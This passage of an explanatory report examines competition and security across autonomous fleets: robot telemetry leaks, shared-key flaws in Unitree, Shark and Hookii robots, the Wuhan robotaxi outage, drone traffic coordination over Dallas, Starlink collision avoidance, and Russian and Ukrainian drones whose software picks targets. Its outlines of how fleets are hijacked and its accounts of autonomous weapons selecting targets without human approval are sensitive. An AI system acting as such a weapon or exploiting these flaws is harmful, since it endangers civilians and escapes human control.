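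A competitor would learn little from a single report, but with months of reports from a whole fleet it could estimate how many robots worked each day, for how long and under what loads, and therefore how much business their operator was doing. A rival manufacturer could use the reports to see which joints overheat or wear out, instead of running years of its own tests. This information could leak without a departing employee, unlike the designs in *Waymo v. Uber*. Because the reports go to the manufacturer's servers, two competing operators that buy the same robots disclose their operations to the same supplier.

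Other robots send more revealing data. A second paper titled *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) examined a robotic lawnmower made by Hookii that sent its location unencrypted every 30 seconds. At least one outside user had downloaded 725 megabytes from the company's message server over 49 days. The paper doesn't identify the user, who may have had permission.

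### Why one failure reaches every machine

Fleets are efficient partly because their machines are alike, but this also means the machines can fail together. Suppose each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. If the break-ins are independent, the operator loses about one robot a year and will almost never lose ten at once. If one shared flaw exposes them all, the average loss is still one a year, but the operator now has a 1% chance each year of losing all 100 on the same day.

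According to *CVE-2025-35027*, the entry for UniPwn in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the firmware of all Unitree models comes from the same codebase, so a mistake in it can affect both robot dogs and humanoids. The robots also share keys, so an intruder who extracts the key from one can use it on the others. Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robot dogs its own key, according to Sabouri.

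Giving each robot its own key doesn't help if the central service gives every key too much access. Each of Shark's connected robot vacuums had its own digital certificate, but a certificate from one could be used to command others in the same cloud region. A researcher took control of a second vacuum that he had bought, and SharkNinja fixed the permissions in July 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. Hookii's system had both shared keys and excessive access. Every mower had the same credentials for the company's message server, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could have used them to send commands to any of the 267 mowers connected to it.

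An intruder who controls the server for remote updates can also send harmful software to robots that are designed to accept its updates. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the safety of physical AI systems, recommends that manufacturers sign their updates so robots can reject forgeries, test each update in a sandbox or simulation, and check the robots again after installation. On the G1, the program that installs updates also receives commands, as *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) points out, so blocking the connection to stop the commands could block security fixes too.

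Engineers can also limit what a hijacked robot is able to do. Sabouri describes a filter, called a control barrier function, that sits between the commands and the motors. Let h be the robot's distance from the nearest person minus a minimum clearance. The filter lets a command through only if

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and rises with h. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest command that meets the condition. If α(h) is 0.5h per second, a robot 2 meters outside the minimum clearance may approach at up to 1 meter per second, and one 0.2 meters outside it at only 0.1. The filter restrains an intruder's commands as well as an operator's mistakes. But it depends on accurate sensor readings, and someone with full control of the computer it runs on could switch it off.

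### A hundred robotaxis stop in Wuhan

A fleet can also stop without being hacked. On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reported. Some were stranded for hours. Police reported no injuries, though *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind.

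The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That suggests a fault rather than an attack, although the investigation was still open the next day. Stopping is often the safest response for a single malfunctioning car, but much less safe when a hundred cars stop at once on busy roads.

Baidu's system failure also hurt its competitors. China suspended new robotaxi licenses and barred companies from adding driverless vehicles to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Baidu's shares fell 3.9%, and its rivals' shares fell less.

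### What deters a rival

None of these cases involves a company seizing or sabotaging a competitor's fleet. The closest allegation in the earlier cases is Richard Jacobs's claim that Uber hacked and spied on competitors, which never led to a verdict. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that sabotage doesn't happen, because a sabotaged fleet can look like a faulty one to outsiders, and a victim may not want to admit a break-in.

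Sabotage between companies is still likely to be rare. Breaking into someone else's computers is a crime in most countries, and in the United States those responsible can go to prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An executive planning sabotage would also have to trust every employee who knew about it.

The chance of getting caught doesn't have to be high. If a company gains G from undetected sabotage and loses L if investigators identify it, the attack stops being worthwhile once the probability of being caught exceeds

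G / (G + L).

With a gain of $20 million and a loss of $2 billion, the threshold is about 1%. For a failing company with only $20 million left to lose, the threshold is 50%. Desperate followers are therefore harder to deter, at least if their managers don't fear prison.

Attacks are hard to trace, since an intruder can work through other people's computers or release a program that spreads by itself. But a Bluetooth attack has to start near a robot, and central services can record who sent each command. The victim might also sue or attack in return. A company that uses Unitree robots would have another reason not to attack, because a program that spreads from robot to robot could infect its own robots.

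The regulator's response also affects how much a competitor can gain from an outage. After the Wuhan outage, a competitor of Baidu could not have used it to add cars. Punishing only the operator at fault, as California did with Cruise, increases the reward for secretly causing a rival's failure. Regulators therefore need to find out whether a fault or an attack stopped a fleet before they decide whom to restrict.

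Copying a rival fleet's data is probably more tempting than stopping the fleet, because copying causes no visible disruption and the benefit can last for years. The deterrents that apply between companies are much weaker in war, when armies openly jam and capture each other's drones.

### Whether haste explains the flaws

Unitree may have made some of these mistakes because it was rushing to sell. Using one key for every robot is simpler than giving each its own, and an ownership check takes time to build and test. But no public internal records show that Unitree's managers chose to ship early because of a rival, whereas employees' accounts and emails suggest that Uber's managers cut safety to catch up.

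The timing of the fixes also suggests that haste was not the whole explanation. Disabling the Go1 key took two days once the flaw was public, so Unitree could probably have done it long before. It may not have noticed or understood the first message on Twitter, which described only a suspicion. Asked why such flaws kept appearing, Makris told IEEE Spectrum that they might be deliberate or the result of sloppy development, and that both would be "equally bad".

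Cost and complexity are other likely causes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found that manufacturers left known flaws unfixed for years because robots are complex and expensive to secure. Unitree's low prices leave less money for security work, and its robots are easy for developers to modify, which gives attackers more ways in. But low prices can't be the whole explanation, because Spanish researchers also found three serious flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a rugged robot dog used by armed forces. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open a control page without a password. Spain's cybersecurity agency said nobody had reported a fix.

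Unitree's record may also look unusually bad because its robots are easy to study. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on them mainly because they are available and affordable. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a study of the Go2, considers the Go2's weaknesses typical of mobile robots. The 2025 analysis of the G1 calls that robot's security the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot. However, the analysis appears to contradict itself, because it credits the G1 with having no secrets built into its software but also reports keys shared across the fleet.

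Weak security is common across the industry. A database launched by a group of robot hackers in December 2026 has confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 robot flaws, or about half, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Customers can compare robots' prices and walking speeds before they buy, but they can't easily see whether two robots share a key. A manufacturer that spends more on security may therefore have to charge more without gaining customers, even when manufacturers aren't rushing to release robots.

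## Delivery drones and satellites that share space with rivals

Robot makers have little reason to help their rivals with security, but competing operators cooperate more readily when their machines could hit each other. Around Dallas, rival delivery companies exchange flight plans before their drones take off. In low Earth orbit, SpaceX's Starlink satellites steer around debris and other operators' satellites more than 30,000 times a month. The drone companies share one procedure backed by a regulator, while satellite operators have no equivalent that applies across borders.

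### Approval to share the sky over Dallas

US drone pilots normally have to keep their aircraft in sight, so a delivery company needs a waiver or exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly farther. In July 2024 the agency authorized Zipline and Alphabet's Wing to make such flights in the same airspace around Dallas, the first time it had let commercial drone fleets overlap (FAA, 2024).

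Air traffic controllers don't direct these drones. Each operator either runs its own flight-planning service, as Wing does, or buys one from a company such as ANRA Technologies. The drone industry asked for this system in 2023, according to *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the US government presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. The FAA accepted services from ANRA and DroneUp in October 2024, and by June 2025 twelve service providers had signed the agreement that governs the network.

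According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, a provider must join the agreement and pass an automated test of whether its software works with other providers' software before the FAA can issue a letter of acceptance. Operators that use the accepted service can count it as a safety measure when they apply for a waiver. An operator may decline to take part but would then need another way to convince the FAA that its drones won't hit a competitor's.

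### Two flights over one crossing

The services follow the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021) from ASTM, an international standards organization. A flight plan consists of one or more four-dimensional volumes, each a block of airspace with a start and an end time. Two plans conflict if a volume from one and a volume from the other share even one point in space and their times overlap.

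Suppose company A's drone will fly east over a road junction and company B's will fly north over the same junction. A files its plan first.

| Plan | Altitude, feet | Time over the junction | Conflict with A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 to 260 | 12:03:00 to 12:04:00 | – |
| B, original | 240 to 300 | 12:03:30 to 12:04:30 | Yes |
| B, 40 seconds later | 240 to 300 | 12:04:10 to 12:05:10 | No |
| B, 30 feet higher | 270 to 330 | 12:03:30 to 12:04:30 | No |

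B's original plan overlaps A's by 20 feet and 30 seconds. That is a conflict even if the drones would have crossed the junction at different times. Raising B's volume by only 20 feet would not resolve it, because both volumes would still include the altitude of 260 feet.

The companies' software resolves the conflict in five steps:

1. A's service registers the flight with a shared discovery service, giving the approximate area and time and its own contact details. The plan receives a version number.
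2. B's service asks the discovery service who else plans to fly nearby and gets the contact details of A's service.
3. B's service requests A's exact volumes, which A's service sends along with the version number.
4. B's service finds the overlap and delays or raises its own flight.
5. B's service registers the new plan and attaches A's version number.

The number proves that B's service had seen A's current plan. If A has since changed the plan, the number is out of date and the discovery service rejects B's filing. The discovery service stores no details of the flights themselves, according to *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, the documentation from InterUSS, an open-source project that maintains the software. In a test report for the US network, InterUSS says the service correctly refused an overlapping plan that lacked the number.

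However, the discovery service doesn't hold the exact volumes, so B's own service has to check that B has avoided A. The system therefore depends on testing each service before it joins and on records that the FAA can inspect later. In its *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), the FAA asks providers to keep their data for 45 days and to supply it within three business days of a request.

Several organizations can run synchronized copies of the discovery service, so no company has to depend on a competitor's server. The designers wanted the system to survive failures and to avoid having to "pick a winner" to host it, according to *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024), a short paper for NASA.

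The standard covers only planning. It doesn't specify how two drones should avoid each other at the last moment, and it doesn't protect against drones outside the network. It does describe how services can warn each other and share a drone's position when the drone strays from its volume, but in September 2025 the US government still listed this among the features to be added.

### What the Dallas results show

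Wing announced in May 2025 that it and a competitor, Flytrex, had begun flying in overlapping areas every day. Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service for simultaneous operations* (2026) covers January and February 2026, when the two companies flew about 8,000 deliveries in two Dallas suburbs, Little Elm and Wylie, and were in the air over the same areas on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the center of Flytrex's operations. The companies reported no airspace conflicts.

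The companies themselves reported zero conflicts. ASTM defines a conflict as an overlap between two plans, and the software exists to stop overlapping plans from going ahead, so the result shows mainly that the software worked as designed. The companies' announcement omits more useful figures: how often drones left their volumes, how close they came to each other, and how many deliveries had to wait.

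Even if "no conflicts" meant no dangerous encounters, 8,000 flights would be a small sample. They would show only that the rate of dangerous encounters was below about one in 2,700 flights, with 95% confidence, by the method Kalra and Paddock applied to robotaxis. CANSO, an association of air traffic organizations, quotes an industry representative who puts overlapping drone flights at 100,000 a month. At that volume, a rate of one in 2,700 would mean about 37 dangerous encounters a month.

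ASTM estimates that planning flights this way makes midair collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The reduction depends mostly on how often drones stray and how many operators take part. If 90% of drones are in the network and all drones mix at random, both drones are in the network in only 81% of the pairs that might meet, so even perfect coordination would leave 19% of the risk. To make collisions 100 times less likely, the network would need 99.5% of the drones.

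### What a competitor can see

A company has to tell nearby competitors where and when it will fly, but it can keep its customers' names, its prices, the contents of its packages and its navigation software secret.

Flight plans are commercially useful to competitors. A delivery plan must include the airspace above the customer's home, so a competitor that saved a few months of plans could estimate which neighborhoods order most, at what hours, and how fast the business is growing. It would receive plans only for areas where it also flies, which are the areas where the two companies compete for customers. The companies have been working out how to limit such uses. Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace World* describes negotiations in Dallas among operators and service providers over rules for sharing data, as six delivery companies prepared to use the same airspace.

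Tesla, by contrast, has kept the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes secret, and it does not have to show them to Waymo to be approved to operate.

### Reserving space early or too widely

When two flights have equal priority and the regulator forbids overlaps, the later plan has to change. A company could gain by filing early or by claiming more room than it needs. ASTM states that its standard sets no rules for fair access and only requires services to log information that could help in writing such rules later. The FAA says the US framework "assures equitable access to shared airspace", but equitable access would have to come from the companies' own agreement.

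A drone flying at 25 meters per second crosses a 6-kilometer corridor in four minutes. Its operator could divide the corridor into six one-kilometer volumes and reserve each for one minute, which allows 40 seconds for the crossing and a margin of 10 seconds on either side. Measured in kilometer-minutes, reserving the whole corridor for the four-minute flight would take up four times as much airspace, and reserving it for an hour would take up 60 times as much.

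But an operator can reserve a large volume in good faith, because ASTM requires monitoring of how reliably its drones stay inside their volumes, and it is easier to stay inside a big one. A better test would compare how much space each company reserves with how much its drones use over many flights. The logs should make that comparison possible, but the published results from Dallas don't include it.

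Hoarding airspace brings little benefit while the sky is fairly empty, since a competitor can wait 40 seconds or climb 30 feet. It would become more tempting around a busy shopping center at lunchtime. Two companies that fly in the same area every day can also retaliate by reserving more themselves, which leaves both worse off. Even without hoarding, giving priority to whoever files first favors a company with scheduled flights over one whose drones take off minutes after a customer orders.

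Priority rules could also give some operators an advantage. DRONELIFE (2026) reports that NASA, the FAA and several companies tested a system that lets emergency drones go ahead of commercial ones. They also simulated a conflict between two high-priority flights. Many delivery companies would have a reason to label their own flights as urgent if they could, so it matters that ASTM leaves priority to the regulator.

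### The unfinished federal rule

The FAA still approves these flights through individual waivers and exemptions. In August 2025 it proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal also covers traffic-management services, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Congress set a deadline of December 7, 2026 for the final version. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the rule had been under White House review since July 10.

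Much of the argument over the proposed rule concerns crewed aircraft. Airplanes and helicopters would lose their right of way to drones in some places unless they broadcast their position.

Requiring companies to share data can also protect those already flying, because the service providers in the network run the committees that oversee its standards and admit newcomers. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026) quotes a senior Transportation Department official as saying that the secretary didn't want "lock-in protection for incumbents" and that the department had taken extra time to avoid tying the rule to one technology. At the same event, Zipline's chief executive complained that uncertainty about the rules drives investors away.

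### How Starlink avoids other satellites

Unlike delivery drones, satellites cannot wait on the ground for a clear route. Starlink satellites use thrusters to maneuver automatically when their predicted path comes too close to another object. Every six months, SpaceX reports the number of maneuvers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the constellation. The table combines figures from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026).

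| Six months ending | Avoidance maneuvers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The number of maneuvers depends on both how crowded the orbits are and how cautious SpaceX is. De Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, warns that during that period SpaceX began moving its satellites at a lower risk of collision, so the rise from 50,666 maneuvers to 144,000 doesn't mean that orbit became almost three times as dangerous.

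In its latest report, SpaceX (2026) gives its threshold for maneuvering as a 3-in-10-million chance of collision, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. If each of the 207,152 maneuvers had responded to a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, skipping them all would have caused an average of 0.06 collisions. Some of the risks were presumably much higher, but nearly all the encounters would have ended harmlessly without a maneuver.

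SpaceX does most of the maneuvering to avoid collisions between Starlink and other operators' satellites. It coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months to May 2026, but outside those agreements other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times. The ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often account for about 13,500 maneuvers. Five are Chinese and four belong to Satellogic, an Earth-imaging company. A satellite that crosses Starlink's orbits can cause many maneuvers just by being there, so these counts don't show that the operators behave badly.

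Two operators that both try to avoid a collision can cause one if they steer in the same direction. SpaceX's usual solution for satellites passing through its orbits is to make the other operator responsible for moving early on, then take over as the closest approach nears. This leaves Starlink time to act if the other satellite doesn't move far enough, and the two companies don't have to contact each other before every encounter.

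This works only if each side has good predictions of where the other's satellites will be. Operators can upload their predictions to Space-Track.org, where a US military unit checks them for possible collisions. SpaceX complains that many operators upload nothing, that some upload physically impossible orbits, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predictions nor contact details. SpaceX has an interest in making these complaints because it wants the FCC to make its competitors publish the same reports.

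### The close approach of December 2025

On December 10, 2025, the Chinese company CAS Space launched nine satellites from Jiuquan in northwestern China. Three days later Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, wrote on X that one of the nine had passed about 200 meters from one of his company's Starlink satellites at an altitude of 560 kilometers. He said nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of satellites already in orbit.

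CAS Space answered that it times its launches to avoid known satellites and debris, and that this is mandatory for all of them. In a second post it added that if the encounter happened about 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, its mission was already over and any coordination was up to the satellites' operators. In *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*, Ma also quotes a vice president of Emposat, which provided tracking and control for nearly all the satellites. He questioned the distance because the US tracks Chinese satellites from outside and may not do so accurately.

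That doubt is reasonable, because a satellite at this altitude travels about 7.6 kilometers per second, so a timing error of 0.03 seconds shifts its predicted position by more than 200 meters. But an estimate too uncertain to establish a near miss could not rule out a collision either.

The best independent account is Jonathan's Space Report (2026), a newsletter by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell. He puts the encounter at about 3:30 a.m. Universal Time on December 12, some 47 hours after launch, and thinks the other satellite may have been the Emirati one. He agrees with CAS Space that the encounter came after the period launch companies normally check. US tracking data did not arrive in time for SpaceX to move its satellite, even though the US Space Force published orbits for this launch faster than it had for similar ones.

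Both companies' accounts can therefore be true. CAS Space may have checked its launch properly, even though nobody had coordinated what happened two days later. SpaceX describes a gap of one day to several weeks between the end of launch checks and the first routine checks of new satellites. It reduces its own risk by releasing Starlink satellites at around 300 kilometers, below most others, and uploading their predicted orbits within hours. If the Chinese operators had also uploaded their predictions, Starlink's automatic system might have been able to react.

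These accounts contain no evidence that CAS Space or its customers were hurrying to beat a competitor. National secrecy or habit explains the missing data at least as well as competition does. The dispute ended politely, with Nicolls thanking CAS Space for responding and saying he hoped for better coordination.

### When rivals coordinate

Rival operators can coordinate most easily when a collision would harm them both. If giving way costs an operator d and a collision costs it C, it should give way when the chance of a collision exceeds d / C. If a delay costs $2 and losing a drone costs $20,000, that threshold is 1 in 10,000. Each company would still prefer the other to wait, but neither gains from a crash, so both are better off with any clear rule about who gives way than with none. In a race to launch first, by contrast, a company can benefit when its rival is cautious.

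A satellite collision also scatters debris that can hit other satellites. Starlink makes up nearly 72% of the satellites in orbit, according to Ma, so SpaceX would suffer much of that damage. SpaceX may therefore benefit from moving its satellites out of everyone's way, even if others take advantage of it. An operator with one small satellite has much less to lose, and some small satellites can't maneuver at all. Relying on SpaceX to move will become harder as Amazon and Chinese companies build large constellations, because two big automatic fleets can't each assume that the other will stay put.

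Having few operators also helps, because they can more easily agree on rules and notice who breaks them. The Dallas network has grown beyond a handful of companies, and the national program had 17 participants in January 2026. Separate agreements between every pair would require 136 negotiations, but with a common standard each company has to connect its software only once. Ma cites an estimate that the US and China could account for about 85% of the satellites in planned constellations. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of those satellites, but no binding one exists.

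The two cases differ most in their regulators. The FAA can refuse to accept a service that doesn't share its plans. The FCC can require reports from the companies it licenses, but it has no such power over a Chinese operator that doesn't want to serve American customers. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the regulator's effect, because a drone can wait on the ground, traffic over Dallas is still light, and the drone companies asked for a shared system before the FAA approved one. The rule may have mainly kept newcomers from taking advantage of an arrangement that the first companies already wanted.

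The cooperation also covers only harm that both companies would suffer, such as a collision. If a Wing drone falls on a house, Flytrex loses little unless the public turns against all delivery drones, so planning flights together gives neither company much reason to share its test results. Militaries whose drones are built to destroy each other don't even share an interest in avoiding collisions.

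## Russia, Ukraine and the move to autonomous drones

Russia and Ukraine have sent millions of drones against each other since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Each side jams the other's drones, shoots them down and takes the wreckage apart, then changes its own machines in response. As a result, software now does some of the pilots' work, and in a small number of drones it picks the targets.

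### How jamming rewards autonomy

A pilot usually steers an attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. The other side can jam the radio signal to cut the drone off from its pilot, or jam satellite navigation so that the drone has no reliable position. It can also attack the pilots, who have become prime targets (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times). A drone that can finish its flight without a pilot avoids some of these defenses.

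Software can take over three separate tasks, which people often lump together as "AI":

| Task | What the software does | Who picks the target | When a radio link is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Compares camera images with stored pictures of the ground | A person | Not for navigation itself |
| Terminal guidance | Steers the drone through the last stretch | A person | Until the person has picked the target |
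| Target selection | Picks an object of a kind that people trained it to recognize | The software, usually within an area that people chose | Not after launch |

Tomahawk cruise missiles already used a version of camera navigation in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russia's long-range weapons.

Terminal guidance is now in regular use. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test of the Lupynis, a small drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot flew it towards a moving car, selected the car on his screen and let go of the controls, and the drone followed by itself. Its onboard computer can take over for about the last 500 meters, so a jammer near the target has no signal to block. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone. In November 2025 another Ukrainian drone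 hit what was probably a Russian tank after losing its link. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, notes in an article republished by Salon that a person had chosen that target.

Radio jamming does not work against a drone with no link at all, as Savanevskyi, a Ukrainian drone specialist, explained in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Handheld detectors that warn people of a drone's radio signal can't detect it either. Defenders then have to hit the drone or fool it. Ukrainian units have used small interceptor drones to shoot down Russia's V2U, a drone with onboard AI, according to *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence*. By June 2025, Russia had begun training the V2U to dodge interceptors, Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports.

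Savanevskyi thinks decoys help only sometimes. The attacker often studies the area beforehand and can quickly retrain the software to tell a dummy from a real vehicle.

### What the wreckage of the V2U shows

On June 9, 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a drone Russia was then using around Sumy in northeastern Ukraine. The service said the drone could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). But a person could also fly these early examples manually over Ukraine's mobile phone network, according to UNITED24 Media.

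In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's government, wrote that he had now examined a third captured V2U drone with no modem, so nobody could have been steering it. Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026) quotes his warning that such a drone could fly along a road or railway looking for something to attack. He also said V2Us had attacked crowds at markets.

A drone without a control link can't be flown remotely, but it may just be following a fixed route to fixed coordinates. The case that the drones select their own targets therefore depends on their software and behavior. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, cites both and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. Calibre Defence is more cautious about Ukraine's original claim, which it says probably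 involves "a lot of nuance".

In the same month as the first Ukrainian description, the Institute for the Study of War, another US research group, wrote that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator, for instance to identify a target. The modems found in early V2Us fit that view, but their later removal weakens it. The market attacks are harder to interpret, because the software may have mistaken a crowd for soldiers, or someone may have sent the drone to a market on purpose.

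### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small, cheap Russian drone called a Molniya flew towards a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

Ukrainian officers and investigators told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Once it was close, its software picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Dubow, a commentator, wrote in the Moscow Times that the drone "determined targets on its own" (Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*), while Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, told Kramer it was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". McAuliffe calls its autonomous targeting less comprehensive than the V2U's.

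Most of this disagreement is about wording. If Kramer's sources are right, people chose the place and the kinds of object to attack, and software chose the specific object. Dubow's sentence leaves out the choices people made, and Kushnikov's plays down the role of the software.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian exile news site's summary of Kramer's report, sets out the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none sending radio signals. In the wreckage of such drones, investigators found small commercial computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its terrain images and the code that defined its targets. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that missing antennas alone would not prove that the software chose a target, which makes the code the most important evidence.

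However, Ukrainian officials are the only public source of information about the code, and they have an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons. The reporters examined the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia, which makes the computer, confirmed only the type of computer in their photographs.

The deaths also had little to do with the final choice of target, because the drone crashed before reaching it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the crash to a failure to get around a building. A drone that worked perfectly would still have struck a gas station in a city. Local officials say Russia has been aiming at gas stations and military recruitment centers in these tests, and Kramer found no clear reason for that choice.

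Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. The claim is narrow, because the CSIS study already mentions civilian casualties from the V2U. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) also summarizes a report that Ukrainian drones had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier. In that test, ten drones flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. McAuliffe doubts that they selected their own targets, because other reports describe them as preprogrammed.

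### What enemies learn from captured drones

An army cannot sue an enemy for taking its designs, as a company can sue a rival, so it has to assume that the enemy will study every drone that fails to explode. Savanevskyi said Ukraine learns of a new Russian system every two or three weeks, when one comes down intact or fails to detonate. Beskrestnov asks the public to report any parts they find.

These finds make it possible to follow the Russian drones over time:

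| Date | What changed on the Russian side | How Ukraine knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The V2U was in use, with a link to an operator | Captured drones |
| September 2025 | The V2U no longer had a link | A third captured drone without a modem |
| By early July 2026 | The cheaper Molniya used the same approach | A drone with a camera and computer but no antenna |
| July 6, 2026 | A Molniya killed three people in Zaporizhzhia | Wreckage from this and other attacks |

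Beskrestnov reported a V2U without a link at most about ten months before the same approach was discovered in the Molniya. Russia may have made the change sooner, since Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Meduza. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Beskrestnov had repeatedly warned that Russia was using the V2U to train its software, and that he called the discovery in the Molniya "a bad sign". Ukraine was therefore warned of the change before the July strike but had no reliable way to stop every such drone.

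This is evidence that Russia copied its own design. It is much harder to show that either army has copied autonomous targeting from the other. The two sides' drones work in similar ways, but UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who says the principle would be the same whoever built them. Both sides face jamming and can buy similar small computers, so they could reach the same solution independently. Similarly, Bot Auto's speed didn't prove that it had copied CreateAI's trucks.

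There is better evidence that each side adapts to counter the other. Ukrainian jamming pushed Russia to rely less on satellite navigation, and Ukrainian interceptors gave Russia a reason to train the V2U to dodge them. Defenders can also learn from a captured drone's code which objects it was trained to attack, at least until the enemy retrains its drones.

### How common autonomous drones are

Drones that finish an attack on their own became more common at the front during 2025, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026). Drones that choose their own targets are still rare. McAuliffe found no reliable counts, but reports suggest that even the broader group of drones with AI functions for target recognition, navigation and guidance makes up only a small percentage of the millions deployed.

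Brave1, a Ukrainian government program for defense technology, says the use of drones with some autonomy grew tenfold in six months. Savanevskyi, who reported the figure, didn't give the starting number, so these drones could still be a small share of the total. He counts navigation and terminal guidance as parts of autonomy, so the growth doesn't show how many drones select their own targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target by themselves.

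It is unclear which side is ahead. Russian state media reported in September 2026 that Beskrestnov thought Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI drones (Скубей (2026), in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*). The outlet has an obvious reason to publicize that view, and Beskrestnov may want to prompt his own government to move faster. Oleksandr Kovalenko, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted by UNN, thinks Ukraine leads in technology but often falls behind in responding to new threats. Savanevskyi said it was too early to speak of mass use by Russia, but he expected it to expand production very quickly once its systems were stable enough.

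### What each government means by human control

Human control is a person's ability to choose, approve or stop a machine's actions in time to affect the outcome. Ukraine and Russia define it differently. According to McAuliffe, Ukraine's defense ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages. Russian officials emphasize the ability to alter or deactivate a system, or to limit the types of target it can attack, but don't insist that a person approve each target.

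Both positions are harder to maintain when drones operate without a communications link. If a Ukrainian drone can't send back a picture, nobody can verify its target at the last moment. Russian operators can't remotely deactivate a drone after launch without a link, so they can control it only through limits they set beforehand.

Ukraine has tested such drones too. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defense minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chose targets without a radio connection, but had not mass-produced it. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from these attacks. Fedorov had earlier called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries with them would be protected, according to Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*. The drone's use in Crimea is hard to reconcile with his ministry's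 rule unless the rule allows exceptions for tests or counts choosing the area as verifying the target.

### Whether operators will stay

Savanevskyi expects full autonomy to change the course of war, and says nobody can stop its development because the advantage it gives is too great. He supports leaving the final decision to a person but doubts that Russia would honor an agreement to do so. Fedorov said in 24 Канал's *Федоров сказав, коли ЗСУ зайдуть на першу лінію оборони* that he expects autonomous drones to fight each other, though he still imagines people planning operations and improving the software.

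An expert interviewed by UNN expects human operators to remain in the short and medium term. He gave the example of a drone that develops a fault while flying 200 kilometers alone and could then threaten friendly forces or civilians. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, thinks a person should make the final decision. Some Ukrainian commanders told The New York Times that the idea of a rapid shift to unmanned battle was detached from the reality of muddy trenches.

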